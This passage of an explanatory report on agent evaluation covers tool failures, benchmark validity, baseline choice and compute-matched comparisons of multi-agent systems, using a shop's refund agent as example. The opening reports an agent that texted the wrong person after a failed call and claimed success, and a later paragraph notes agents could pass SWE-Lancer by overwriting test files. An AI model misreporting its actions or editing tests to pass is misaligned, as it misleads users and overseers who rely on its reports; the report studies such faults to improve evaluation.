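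In one example, a user asked for recipes that take under 20 minutes, then asked for details of the fifth and seventh on the agent's list. The agent fetched two sponsored recipes that weren't on it. In another, the user wanted to text the last person who had messaged them. The agent's request for all the messages failed, with an error message suggesting that a request for recent ones would work. The agent instead texted John Hill, the first name in the contacts, and reported success. A refund agent that paid the first customer named Hill in the database would do the same kind of harm, and a test with tools that always worked would not reveal it.

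The drop from 59.8% to 47.0% doesn't transfer directly to a shop. The benchmark used a language model instead of data from real systems to decide which complications were likely for which functions, so it doesn't measure how common they are. The shop can count them in its own logs. If 30% of its order lookups returned irrelevant entries and the refund agent were as sensitive as the average model in the study, call accuracy would be 0.7 × 59.8 + 0.3 × 47.0, or about 56%, a loss of about 4 points instead of 13. Newer models may lose less, and an agent that makes ten calls in a conversation has ten chances to make a mistake, so the shop should run the agent on its own tools before relying on the estimate.

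### Whether the losses multiply

These differences occur together, so a single number for their combined effect would be useful. Caban proposes a model that gives validity a value between 0 and 1 at each of three stages. In task design, validity depends on how closely the test tasks match the ones that matter; in simulation, on how closely results with simulated users match results with people; and in grading, on how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. The validity of the whole evaluation is at most the product of the three values.

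Suppose an evaluation loses 30% of its validity at task design, 20% at simulation and 25% at grading. An evaluator who checked only the grading would think that 75% remained. In Caban's model, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. Multiplying the values assumes that the losses at the three stages are independent. Suppose each value is the share of test conversations that a stage leaves sound. If the bad tasks, bad simulations and bad grades all fall on the same conversations, 70% of conversations are sound, well above the 42% limit. If they never overlap, 30 + 20 + 25 = 75% are faulty and only 25% are sound. The product is correct when the faults are independent, but nobody knows how often they are. Faults could easily overlap when, for example, an awkward request about a gift card confuses both the simulated customer and the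 grader.

The three values are also different kinds of quantity. Caban defines the first as one minus a distance between two mixtures of tasks, and the other two as measures of agreement, so their product has no clear meaning. A test with low validity can underrate an agent as well as overrate it, so a buyer can't multiply the refund agent's 88% by 0.42 and expect 37% of requests to succeed.

Caban applied the model to five published benchmark set-ups and couldn't calculate a total for any of them. For τ-bench's shop tasks, the value for task design is 0.62, but it comes from a different set of tasks, the airline ones, 38% of which an agent could pass by doing nothing. The value for simulation is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, derived from the gaps that Seshadri and colleagues measured. Grading has no value because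 Caban measures it by agreement between raters, and τ-bench grades with a single program that compares databases.

Evaluators can still compare such a program's verdicts with people's judgments. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements aren't errors by the program, since a customer may well be satisfied with a refund that the policy forbids. A shop would want to know both whether the customer was satisfied and whether the agent followed the policy, but the program's single score covers only the policy.

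Caban's model is most useful as a reminder to check every stage. Improving the grader does little good when the test tasks are nothing like the shop's. The arithmetic cannot support the thresholds Caban suggests, such as redesigning any evaluation whose product is 0.30 or less.

### The case for simplified tests

Not every test should copy the deployment as closely as possible. A simplified test needs few resources, and evaluators can repeat it exactly. Real customers' requests vary, so if the success rate changes after a developer edits a prompt, the cause might be a change in the requests. Realistic tests can also take a long time to build. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data for a benchmark, and others found that their clients' tools and rules differed too much for a shared benchmark.

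Simulation has a statistical advantage for comparing versions of an agent. Suppose two agents each handle 165 conversations with people and both succeed about 64% of the time. The 95% margin on the difference between them is about 10 points, so the test would probably miss a real improvement of five points. Ten simulated runs of each task would cut the margin to about three points, and the only expense would be computing. Despite their findings, Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons.

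If an overly helpful simulator adds 14 points to both agents' scores, the better agent still wins. But the ranking can be wrong if one agent depends on that help more than the other. For example, one refund agent might ask for a missing order number while another guesses. If the simulated customer always gives the number, both could score 88%, and a shop that chose the second agent would discover the difference only after buying it. Neither simulation study had people test several agents side by side, so how often simulators rank agents wrongly is still unknown.

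Zhou and colleagues suggest doing most of the comparison with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each area of work and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluators then report whether the ranking stayed the same. The shop might run all 200 requests on every new release and, before a purchase, have staff play customers in 50 conversations drawn from past messages.

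Making a test more realistic also need not mean giving up much control. *Beyond Perfect APIs* kept the conversation fixed and changed one thing about the tool to measure its effect. The vendor could do the same for each row of the shop's table, rerunning the 200 requests separately with customers who don't know their order number, with adverts in the search results, and with a limit of 15 steps. If the missing order number lowers the score by 15 points and the other two changes lower it by one point each, the shop knows which problem to ask the vendor to fix. A final run with all the changes together would show whether the losses add up, overlap or make each other worse.

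## Choosing a comparison system

Even on a realistic test, a score is hard to interpret alone. An 88% success rate is impressive if nothing else gets past 50%, and poor if the shop's staff manage 98%. Evaluators therefore report a baseline, and the choice of baseline depends on what they want to find out. An agent that does nothing shows whether the test can be passed without doing the task. A simple agent with a good model shows whether a complicated agent needs its extra components. The best available rival shows whether the agent improves on existing ones. The process now in use, whether people or software, shows whether a buyer should switch. Research papers seldom include the current process, but it is usually the most important comparison for a buyer.

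### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns an empty reply passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. In the tasks the empty-reply agent passed, the customer wants something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so refusing the request and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged.

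The do-nothing agent passed 6% of the shop tasks, or about seven of 115. Wang and Sang's small model solved as many without a single working tool call. Another trivial agent, which replied with the entire contents of the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because for some tasks the grader checks only whether the reply contains a piece of text.

Zhu and colleagues found these problems while applying their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity (an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question), outcome validity (the grader passes an attempt if and only if it succeeded) and reporting. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

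The counts include both small and large faults. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with task faults only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of important software. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs also among the seven, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points. The audit dates from July 2025, so maintainers may have repaired some of this, but new benchmarks still have such problems. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for faults in ScienceAgentBench, which experts had already reviewed several times, and its authors confirmed 12 faults.

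Of the ten benchmarks, six reported a human or other non-AI result, but only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a trivial one (the results of a search engine). The omission is strange because a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort to run. Such an agent could pass tasks with nothing to change, but those tasks belong in the test because a shop wants an agent that refuses improper requests. The evaluators could report them separately, and the grader could check that the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it was refusing.

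### Leaving out the simple method

Developers of a complicated agent have little incentive to find out whether a simple one would do as well. Memory systems for agents are a well-documented case. An agent that deals with the same customer for months builds up a long history, and reading all of it for every question is expensive. A memory system uses a language model to extract facts from the history and store them compactly. Two simpler options are to have the model read the full history anyway, or to use ordinary search software to find the most relevant old messages and pass those to the model.

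*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with plain search on three benchmarks, using three models. The memory systems beat a plain search that looked through the history twice in only 9 of the 99 comparisons. All nine wins came on the two benchmarks that demand more than finding a fact, and none on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long conversations that suits plain search. Memory systems may therefore do better on harder tests, but they usually lost on those too.

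He and colleagues also reviewed the papers that introduced these systems, along with five other influential papers on memory. Only three reported a plain-search baseline. A reader can spot this omission in the results table. If every row is a memory system, the table can show which one is best, but not whether an agent needs one.

A well-known simple baseline for coding agents is mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines that gives the model a single command-line tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with this harness and 63.7% with the vendor's own. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% with the minimal harness and 76.2% with its vendor's. The narrower gap fits the pattern in Harness-Bench, where stronger models were less sensitive to the harness, although vendors report their own figures.

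In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) made a more careful comparison by including reruns, in which the same model attempts the same tasks again in the same harness. Averaged over four models on up to 445 tasks, Claude Code, a full commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On 45 harder tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. The harness did matter with some models, as OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.

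The extra code in commercial harnesses can still be useful. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, finds that the large ones differ from the minimal one mainly in safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility, none of which a completion score measures directly. But a vendor that says its harness raises the success rate should compare it with something like mini-SWE-agent and include a rerun.

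Omitting simple methods is now hard to excuse, because AI can build them. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from published deep-learning studies in biology and other sciences and had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline for each. They measured the share of the published method's gain that the baseline recovered:

(baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

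The trivial score is what a predictor would get by, for example, always giving the average. The median share was 95.5%, and the baseline matched or beat the published method in 12 of the 36 studies. These studies involved prediction tasks rather than agent tasks, and Claude could usually read the published score in the task files, which gave it a target. Still, each attempt needed only one script with a 30-minute limit.

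The formula also works for agents. Suppose a do-nothing agent would pass 20% of the refund agent's test requests. The refund agent gains 88 − 20 = 68 points over it and the baseline gains 76 − 20 = 56, so the baseline recovers 56/68, or 82%, of the refund agent's gain. If the do-nothing agent passed 60%, the baseline would recover 16/28, or 57%. The refund agent leads the baseline by 12 points in both cases, but that lead is a much larger share of its gain in the second.

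### Old models

If the baseline runs on an older model than the agent, the newer model may account for the agent's whole lead. A results table that doesn't name the model in each row is suspicious, because readers can't check for this. Running both systems on the same old model creates a subtler problem, since agent components that help a weak model may not help a strong one.

Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, a separate study from the one by He and colleagues, tested the memory system Mem0 against giving the model the full history. The test was one conversation of 419 messages, with 152 questions about it. The percentages of correct answers were:

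| Model | Full history | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 95 |

Peng ran each combination only once, and the four-point lead with GPT-4o-mini is about six of the 152 questions, so it could be luck. The 12-point deficit with GPT-6 Luna is harder to attribute to luck. With Claude Opus 5.5, building Mem0's store cost $25.88 before any questions were asked, while answering all 152 questions from the full history cost $17.84.

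By contrast, *MemMachine* (2026), which introduces a memory system, argues that memory beats the full history even when the history fits into the model's input, because models use information in the middle of long texts poorly. The GPT-4o-mini row fits this claim, but the other rows don't. A paper that still tests only on GPT-4o-mini in late 2026 therefore doesn't show whether its method helps on the models people now use.

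The full history isn't always a strong baseline either. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized Qwen model on LongMemEval-S. It got 22% right when it read up to 100,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one) and 78% with plain search. A memory system that scored 50% would more than double the first result but fall 28 points short of the second. Evaluators should run both simple methods and report the better one.

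### Default settings, missing information and badly connected rivals

Developers spend months tuning their own system and often only an afternoon tuning the one they compare it with. He et al. saw how much this can matter when they checked whether they had treated the memory systems fairly. MemOS scored 45.6% on LongMemEval-S with its default settings, and 76.6% once the step that reorders its search results was working properly. Plain search scored 81.4%, so using the default settings would have increased its lead over MemOS from about 5 points to about 36.

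The simple baseline can be put at the same disadvantage. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, plain search with an older, smaller search model scored 63.2%, just behind a memory system called LightMem at 64.0%. A newer search model raised plain search to 78.0%, 14 points ahead of LightMem, but this comparison was also unfair because LightMem still used the old search model. When the researchers gave every system the same newer model and limited the text each could pass to the answering model, the best plain search scored 73.2% and the best memory system 69.0%, a lead of about 4 points.

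A reader can often catch an untuned baseline by comparing its score with the one its developers published. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this comparison in 2025 for seven popular papers that claimed to improve the reasoning of language models through further training. In most of the papers, the scores reported for the models before training were far below the official ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. Using the correct answer formats and recommended settings could have produced the reported gains without any training.

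Baselines can also lack a tool or information that the tested system has. In Peng's study, the coding agent Pi, which searches the history with its own tools, scored 99% with Claude Opus 5.5, against 95% for the full-history method. But some messages shared photos, and only the coding agents could read the captions. Peng also reports results for the 88 questions that didn't depend on a photo, where Pi got one more answer right than the full-history method. Readers can check for this problem by listing what each system could read and do, then asking whether the baseline had what it needed to complete every task. If the refund agent's baseline has no access to delivery records, it can't settle a claim about a missing parcel, however good its model is.

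A bad connection between a rival system and the benchmark can do the most damage to a comparison. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports scores for the model GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness on software problems. With a minimal connection, the model had to write out its changes in a strict text format, and small errors in line numbers made the files unusable. It solved 19.3% of the problems this way, and 71.2% when the test software collected the changes from the edited files instead. A breakdown of failures helps readers spot this fault in a paper, because the rival will mostly fail on formatting or produce no answer.

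The safest way to compare against a rival system is to reproduce its published result before running it on the new test, or to ask its developers to set it up. Copying the published score avoids a bad reimplementation, but that score may come from different data or tuning. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which examines methods that apply language models to networks of linked data, recommends marking copied numbers, copying only when the data and tuning match, and giving simple baselines the same tuning budget as the new method. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) adds that authors usually choose which rivals to include, so it is also worth checking whether a market leader is missing. It cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 had understated the standard methods' performance.

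### Comparing with people

A claim that an agent "beats human staff" means little without details of the staff. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, and its items on human baselines suit most fields. Evaluators who follow it report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- the people's results, with any differences between their test and the AI's
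- the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use
- if nobody took the test, why a human comparison was not appropriate or feasible, and another reference point, such as expert judgement or earlier models' scores

Developers don't yet do this reliably. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they included many of the details inconsistently and left out a few.

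The human score depends on who the people were, how much time they had and what tools they could use. Suppose the refund agent's vendor reports that people completed 80% of the 200 requests. If they were temporary workers who had first read the refund policy that morning, the shop's experienced clerks would probably do better. If each person had two minutes per request and the agent had 30 steps, the people may have run out of time. A clerk in the shop can also read notes from earlier calls or ask a colleague, which the people tested may not have been able to do.

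Chances to revise also affect the comparison. An agent whose first order lookup fails can try again, while the test software may not let a person reopen a case after pressing "refund". In a real shop, a clerk who notices a mistake an hour later can ring the customer to correct it. A fair test gives people and the agent the same chances to correct mistakes, or gives each the chances they would have at work and reports the difference.

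A human comparison needs enough people as well as enough requests. If two clerks handle 100 requests each and complete 98 and 88 of them, the 93% average is a very rough estimate for clerks in general, even though it is precise for those two. Automated grading can also be unfair to people. If an experienced clerk refunds a loyal customer one day after the deadline, with the manager's approval, a program that compares databases would count that as a failure.

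### When a weak baseline is reasonable

One defence of comparing against older systems is that readers can follow progress over years without anyone rebuilding those systems. *ReflexGrad* (2025), for example, tests its method on 134 text-based household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark because the earlier methods in its comparison had all reported results on the same set. The defence holds if the old results came from the same tasks under similar limits and the comparison also includes a strong current system. Without a strong current system, each paper in a series can beat the previous one while all of them still lose to a newer model in a minimal harness.

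The other defence of a weak baseline is that it can isolate one component. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) studies harnesses that improve themselves by learning from their own runs. It starts them from a deliberately stripped version with two sentences of instructions, one tool and no advice about testing or checking the work, so any such advice in the final harness must have come from the runs. The researchers also report mini-SWE-agent's results as a reference for what careful human design achieves.

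This works because the claim is about what the harness learned. The same stripped-down baseline couldn't show that self-improving harnesses are the best available. Component tests can also exaggerate a component's value, since a rule such as "run the tests before finishing" may help a bare harness a great deal and add nothing to one that already has it. *MemDelta* (2026), a protocol for testing memory systems, deals with this by changing one thing at a time, such as the search method or the model, and checking whether the conclusion still holds after each change.

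### What the refund agent has to beat

The shop in the example now takes refund requests through a web form. The form settles simple returns by itself, and staff deal with the rest. Suppose the vendor agreed to run every comparison on the same 200 requests, with these invented results:

| System | Question it answers | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Is the test trivial? | 20% |
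| The vendor's baseline | Depends on what it is | 76% |
| The same model with the policy, the tools and a minimal harness | Is the vendor's harness needed? | 85% |
| The best rival product | Is this an advance? | 87% |
| **The refund agent** | | **88%** |
| The web form and staff | Should the shop switch? | 98.5% |

Four requests in five call for some action, so the test isn't trivial, but the vendor's 12-point lead comes mostly from its choice of baseline. If that baseline was its own previous release, the lead shows that the product has improved, which is useful to the vendor's developers but of little interest to the shop. The minimal agent is only three points behind, a difference of six requests. If the two agents had different outcomes on 20 requests and the refund agent succeeded on 13 of those, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The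 one-point lead over the rival is even weaker evidence that the refund agent is better.

To decide whether to switch, the shop has to compare whole processes. With the earlier split of 150 simple returns and 50 complicated requests, the form handles every simple return correctly. Staff spend ten minutes on each complicated request and complete 47 of them. Together, the form and staff complete 197 requests and make three mistakes, using 8 hours 20 minutes of staff time.

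Now suppose the refund agent replaces the form. It completes 176 requests and fails on 24. It recognises 14 of those failures and passes them to staff, who complete 13, and it gets the other 10 wrong without anyone noticing. The shop has 189 completed requests, 11 mistakes and 2 hours 20 minutes of staff time. Compared with the form, that saves six hours but adds eight mistakes. At £15 an hour the saving is £90, so the switch is worthwhile only if an extra mistake costs less than about £11, not counting the price of the agent. A clerk could catch some of the 10 unnoticed mistakes by checking the agent's other 186 cases, but at two minutes each that would take more than six hours and use up the saving.

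The shop could also keep the form and give the agent only the complicated requests. The agent's score would then be the 70% from the earlier split rather than 88%, while staff complete 94% of the same requests. The agent might still be worth having if it reliably recognised the cases it couldn't handle, because staff would then have far fewer to handle themselves. The shop can test this by giving its staff and the agent the same 50 complicated requests from its own records, and counting the agent's unnoticed mistakes separately from the cases it hands over.

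## Matching the compute given to each system

Even a well-chosen, well-tuned baseline is at an unfair disadvantage if it gets one attempt at each task and the system it is compared with gets twenty. Some agents call their model once per step, while others run a planner, a worker and a checker, or have five copies of a model debate the answer. If the debating copies score higher than a single call, the debate may have helped, but the extra calls could have raised the score without it.

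### Extra attempts raise a score by themselves

If a model correctly decides whether a purchase is within the refund period 70% of the time, a harness that asks it five times, without sharing answers between runs, and takes the majority answer will be right 84% of the time, provided the errors are independent. The gain is usually smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and voting lowers accuracy on a yes-or-no question that the model usually gets wrong. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can also raise its score.

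The gains can be much larger when software can check each answer, because only one attempt has to succeed. The call for cost-controlled evaluation of agents goes back largely to *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, several of whom later built the HAL leaderboard. The paper tested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. The agents debug failed code, search through alternative solutions, or write reflections on what went wrong.

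The researchers' own baselines simply rerun a model when an attempt fails. "Retry" reruns the same model up to five times until its code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, which controls how random the output is, with each attempt. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after failures. Warming was about as accurate as the best agent, and the difference was not significant. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced the agents had reported cost as a main result.

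Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators should control for cost even if they only want to find good designs, because simply retrying can raise accuracy without any new idea. They accept that elaborate methods may help on harder programming tasks.

Retrying also requires a way to check each attempt. The refund agent can't pay a customer five times to find the right amount, but its harness could ask the model for several proposed refunds and pay the amount that most of them agree on. If the refund agent uses a team of models, taking this vote over one model's answers is a fairer baseline than having one model answer once.

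### Which baseline can support or rule out a gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a procedure for such comparisons. Evaluators record six resources for each system:

- thinking tokens, which the model writes while reasoning
- total tokens, read and written, over all calls
- money
- time
- the number of independent attempts
- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as a program that runs tests

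Two different systems rarely match on all six resources. So before seeing any results, evaluators declare which ones they will match. For the rest, they report the measured value or say that it is unknown.

The procedure also sorts baselines by how much a comparison with them can show:

| Baseline | What it does | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass (A) | Answers once | The whole difference, with teamwork and extra computing mixed together |
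| Repeated sampling (B) | Answers several times independently, then votes | Whether communication adds anything to extra attempts |
| Matched resource (C) | Works under the same limit, such as equal thinking tokens | Which system wins under that limit, but not under others |
| Measured curve (D) | Runs at many budgets | The gap at the team's own cost |

A baseline can support a claimed gain only if it scored lower than the team while using at least as much of every declared resource. It can rule out a gain if it scored at least as high as the team while using no more of any of them. Any other result is inconclusive.

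Suppose the refund agent is a team of three model copies that uses 50,000 tokens per request, and the minimal agent in the earlier comparison used 20,000. The refund agent's three-point lead, 88% of requests completed against 85%, then isn't evidence that teamwork helps, because the minimal agent might have caught up with more tokens. The team would show a gain over a single agent that completed 87% with 60,000 tokens, but not over one that completed 89% with 40,000.

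The rule treats the two claims differently because extra compute can't hurt the best possible single agent, which could leave it unused. If a baseline matches the team with less compute, then the best single agent would do at least as well as the team when given equal compute. A baseline that loses despite having more compute shows only that the team beat that baseline, since a better single agent may exist. Small leads can still arise by chance, so evaluators also need an interval around the difference.

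### How many single answers cost as much as a debate

To compare a debate with repeated sampling at equal tokens, evaluators need to know how many independent samples would use as many tokens as the debate. Suppose K copies of a model debate for T rounds, counting their opening answers as the first round. Each copy reads a prompt of c tokens and writes an answer of ℓ tokens, so one independent sample uses c + ℓ tokens.

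In every round, each of the K copies reads the prompt and writes an answer, which adds up to KT(c + ℓ) tokens. In every round after the first, each copy also reads the latest answers of the K − 1 others. That adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

The number k is how many samples the baseline should get, and r is the answer's share of one sample's tokens.

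If a debate has five copies, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), then k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. Suppose the prompt and each answer are 500 tokens long. The first round uses 5,000 tokens. In the second, each copy reads the prompt and four answers and writes a new answer, which takes 3,000 tokens, or 15,000 for all five. The debate uses 20,000 tokens in total, as much as 20 samples of 1,000 each. A baseline given only five samples, one for each copy in the debate, would use a quarter of the tokens.

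Systems that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because providers usually charge more for written tokens than for read ones. The debate above reads 15,000 tokens and writes 5,000, while the 20 samples read 10,000 and write 10,000. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the samples cost 50% more than the debate, and the debate's budget would buy only about 13 samples. A three-round debate uses as many tokens as 35 samples if each copy reads only the latest answers, and as many as 52 to 53 samples if each copy rereads all the earlier answers each round.

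### Whether multi-agent gains survive a stronger baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then re-examined nine published studies. Five of them compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single pass and repeated sampling, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over repeated sampling.

Weak baselines are only part of the explanation, since only 15 of the 53 original leads were large enough to distinguish from chance. The nine studies were also not a random selection, as six were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 multi-agent configurations. The 53 cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often published claims are wrong, but they do show that a lead over a single pass is poor evidence that teamwork helps.

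One of the nine, by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested two small models on seven sets of questions. Averaged over both models and all seven sets, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.670 |
| Five copies debating for two rounds | 0.715 |
| Majority vote of five copies | 0.747 |

The vote used the answers that the five copies wrote before reading one another's, so it took less compute than the debate, and it scored about 3 points higher. By the rule above, debate therefore produced no gain in this test, though a paper that reported only the first two rows could claim one of 4.5 points. Choi and colleagues don't count the opening answers as a round, so their two-round debate is T = 3 in the formula. With r = 0.5, it would use as much compute as 35 samples.

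With the Qwen model, voting's higher average came entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, both methods scored about 73%. With the Llama model, voting did better than debate on five of the seven sets.

Debate can make answers worse because a copy of the model may abandon a correct answer after reading several wrong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong copy switches to the right answer 20% of the time, and a right copy switches to a wrong one 10% of the time. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, so it falls if it started at 75% and rises if it started at 50%. In an experiment with a small Llama model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five debating copies all agreed on a wrong answer, which voting can't correct, on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

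Most of the tasks in the nine studies were question answering, and none was deployed work. Voting suits questions with one short answer, but votes are harder to count when an agent takes twenty steps to handle a customer's order. The results may therefore not apply to a shop's refund agent.

### A planner and a critic at measured cost

In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld, which take many steps. A planner sets sub-goals, an executor chooses each action, and a critic comments when progress stalls. All three use the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Search software rewrote the prompts and kept versions that didn't lower the score on separate tasks. The search was allowed the same number of model calls for the team as for the single agent.

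| System | Tasks completed | Calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, original prompt | 65.7% | 18.7 | 5,600 |
| Single agent, improved prompt | 75.4% | 18.0 | 5,400 |
| Team, improved prompts | 76.9% | 32.2 | 9,700 |

Adding the planner and critic raised the success rate by 0.015, or two tasks, and used 79% more calls, about 950 for each additional task completed. The team completed nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent completed seven that the team failed, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The search ended with empty prompts for the planner and critic, so both roles used their default instructions.

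This is weaker evidence against teams than the paper's title suggests. The budgets were equal during the search but not during the final test, where the single agent used fewer calls and scored slightly lower. Under the PACE rule, that result is inconclusive. With only 134 tasks, the 95% interval for the team's advantage runs from about −4 to +7 points. A stronger model might also make better use of separate roles. On WebShop, an online shopping test, the single agent scored higher than the team (0.245 to 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1) with fewer calls, but that difference in scores could also be due to chance.

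### Where several agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. In financial analysis, agents can work at the same time, with one reading company filings while another reads the news. A team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% on that benchmark, against 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Across all six benchmarks, the average difference between teams and single agents was close to zero.

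The researchers gave the agent teams and the single agent the same maximum number of iterations, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The teams' gain on financial analysis therefore holds for equal iteration limits. A buyer who pays by the token doesn't know whether a single agent would have matched it with the same spending.

The evidence for teams is stronger in web browsing. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026), a manager model split each task into subtasks, and up to four agents worked on them at once on separate virtual computers. The manager revised the plan as results came in. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long web tasks, success rose from 8.5% with a single agent to 34.0% with the team, and the median time fell from 162 to 110 minutes. The manager was Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the agents it managed, but success was still 32.0%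 when the manager used the same model as the agents.

Koh and colleagues also let a single agent try 36 desktop tasks up to eight times each, stopping as soon as the grader reported a success. No deployed agent has that advantage, but the team of agents still did better than the single agent at equal numbers of actions, up to 200. The count left out the manager's calls, which also cost money. On shorter web tasks with little to divide up, the team scored only 3.4 points higher and took 34 minutes instead of 19.

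A team may also be able to make good use of a larger budget than one agent can. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which concerns code that comes with a proof of correctness, giving one team more calls was better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For an agent working alone, starting a second run was better after about 22 calls. A single-agent baseline with a large budget should therefore get several fresh attempts instead of one long run.

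Ordinary code can account for part of a team's success. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that teams designed automatically by software usually did worse than a vote among five answers, at up to ten times the cost. Their own hand-built team scored 96.5% on an invented finance task, against 57.0% for the comparison system. But an ordinary program assigned that team's work and made the final comparison between investors. A single agent with the same program might also have done much better.

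Agents can gain from talking when each has information that the others lack. If they all read the same documents, their messages add no new evidence. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts, when both had the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that information gets lost when one agent summarises its work for another. But a shop's agent may not have access to a courier's delivery records, and the courier's agent may not have access to the shop's orders, so one has to ask the other.

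Discussion doesn't guarantee that agents will use what they learn from each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents part of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote without discussion and 25% for random guessing. One agent that read all the evidence scored 92.5%, using a small fraction of the tokens. The agents all used one small model, and better models may share information more effectively, but a developer who can put all the evidence in one prompt should try that first.

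Time limits can favour either design. Independent samples can run at the same time, so a vote adds little delay, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. But ten agents can search ten websites much sooner than one agent can. When a customer is waiting on the phone, the evaluator should match the systems on response time, even if one uses more tokens.

### What to report

Any of the usual measures of resource use can mislead when reported alone. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reviews a contest for industrial maintenance agents in which the single-agent tasks used nearly twice as many tokens on average as the multi-agent ones, although the multi-agent tasks took the longest. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that using several agents saves tokens, but a table with only token counts would have left out the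 difference in time.

For the refund agent, the vendor could report these invented figures, per request:

| System | Completed | Model calls | Tokens | Cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal harness | 85% | 8 | 20,000 | 4p | 20 s |
| One agent, vote of three proposals | 87% | 24 | 60,000 | 12p | 25 s |
| **The refund agent** | **88%** | **20** | **50,000** | **10p** | **60 s** |

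The calls should include those made by planners, checkers and coordinators. The vendor should list tokens read separately from tokens written, and give the date of the prices, so that the shop can recalculate the cost when prices change. Kapoor and colleagues recommend money as the measure for people choosing a product, but researchers comparing models often avoid it because prices fall over time and large developers can charge less.

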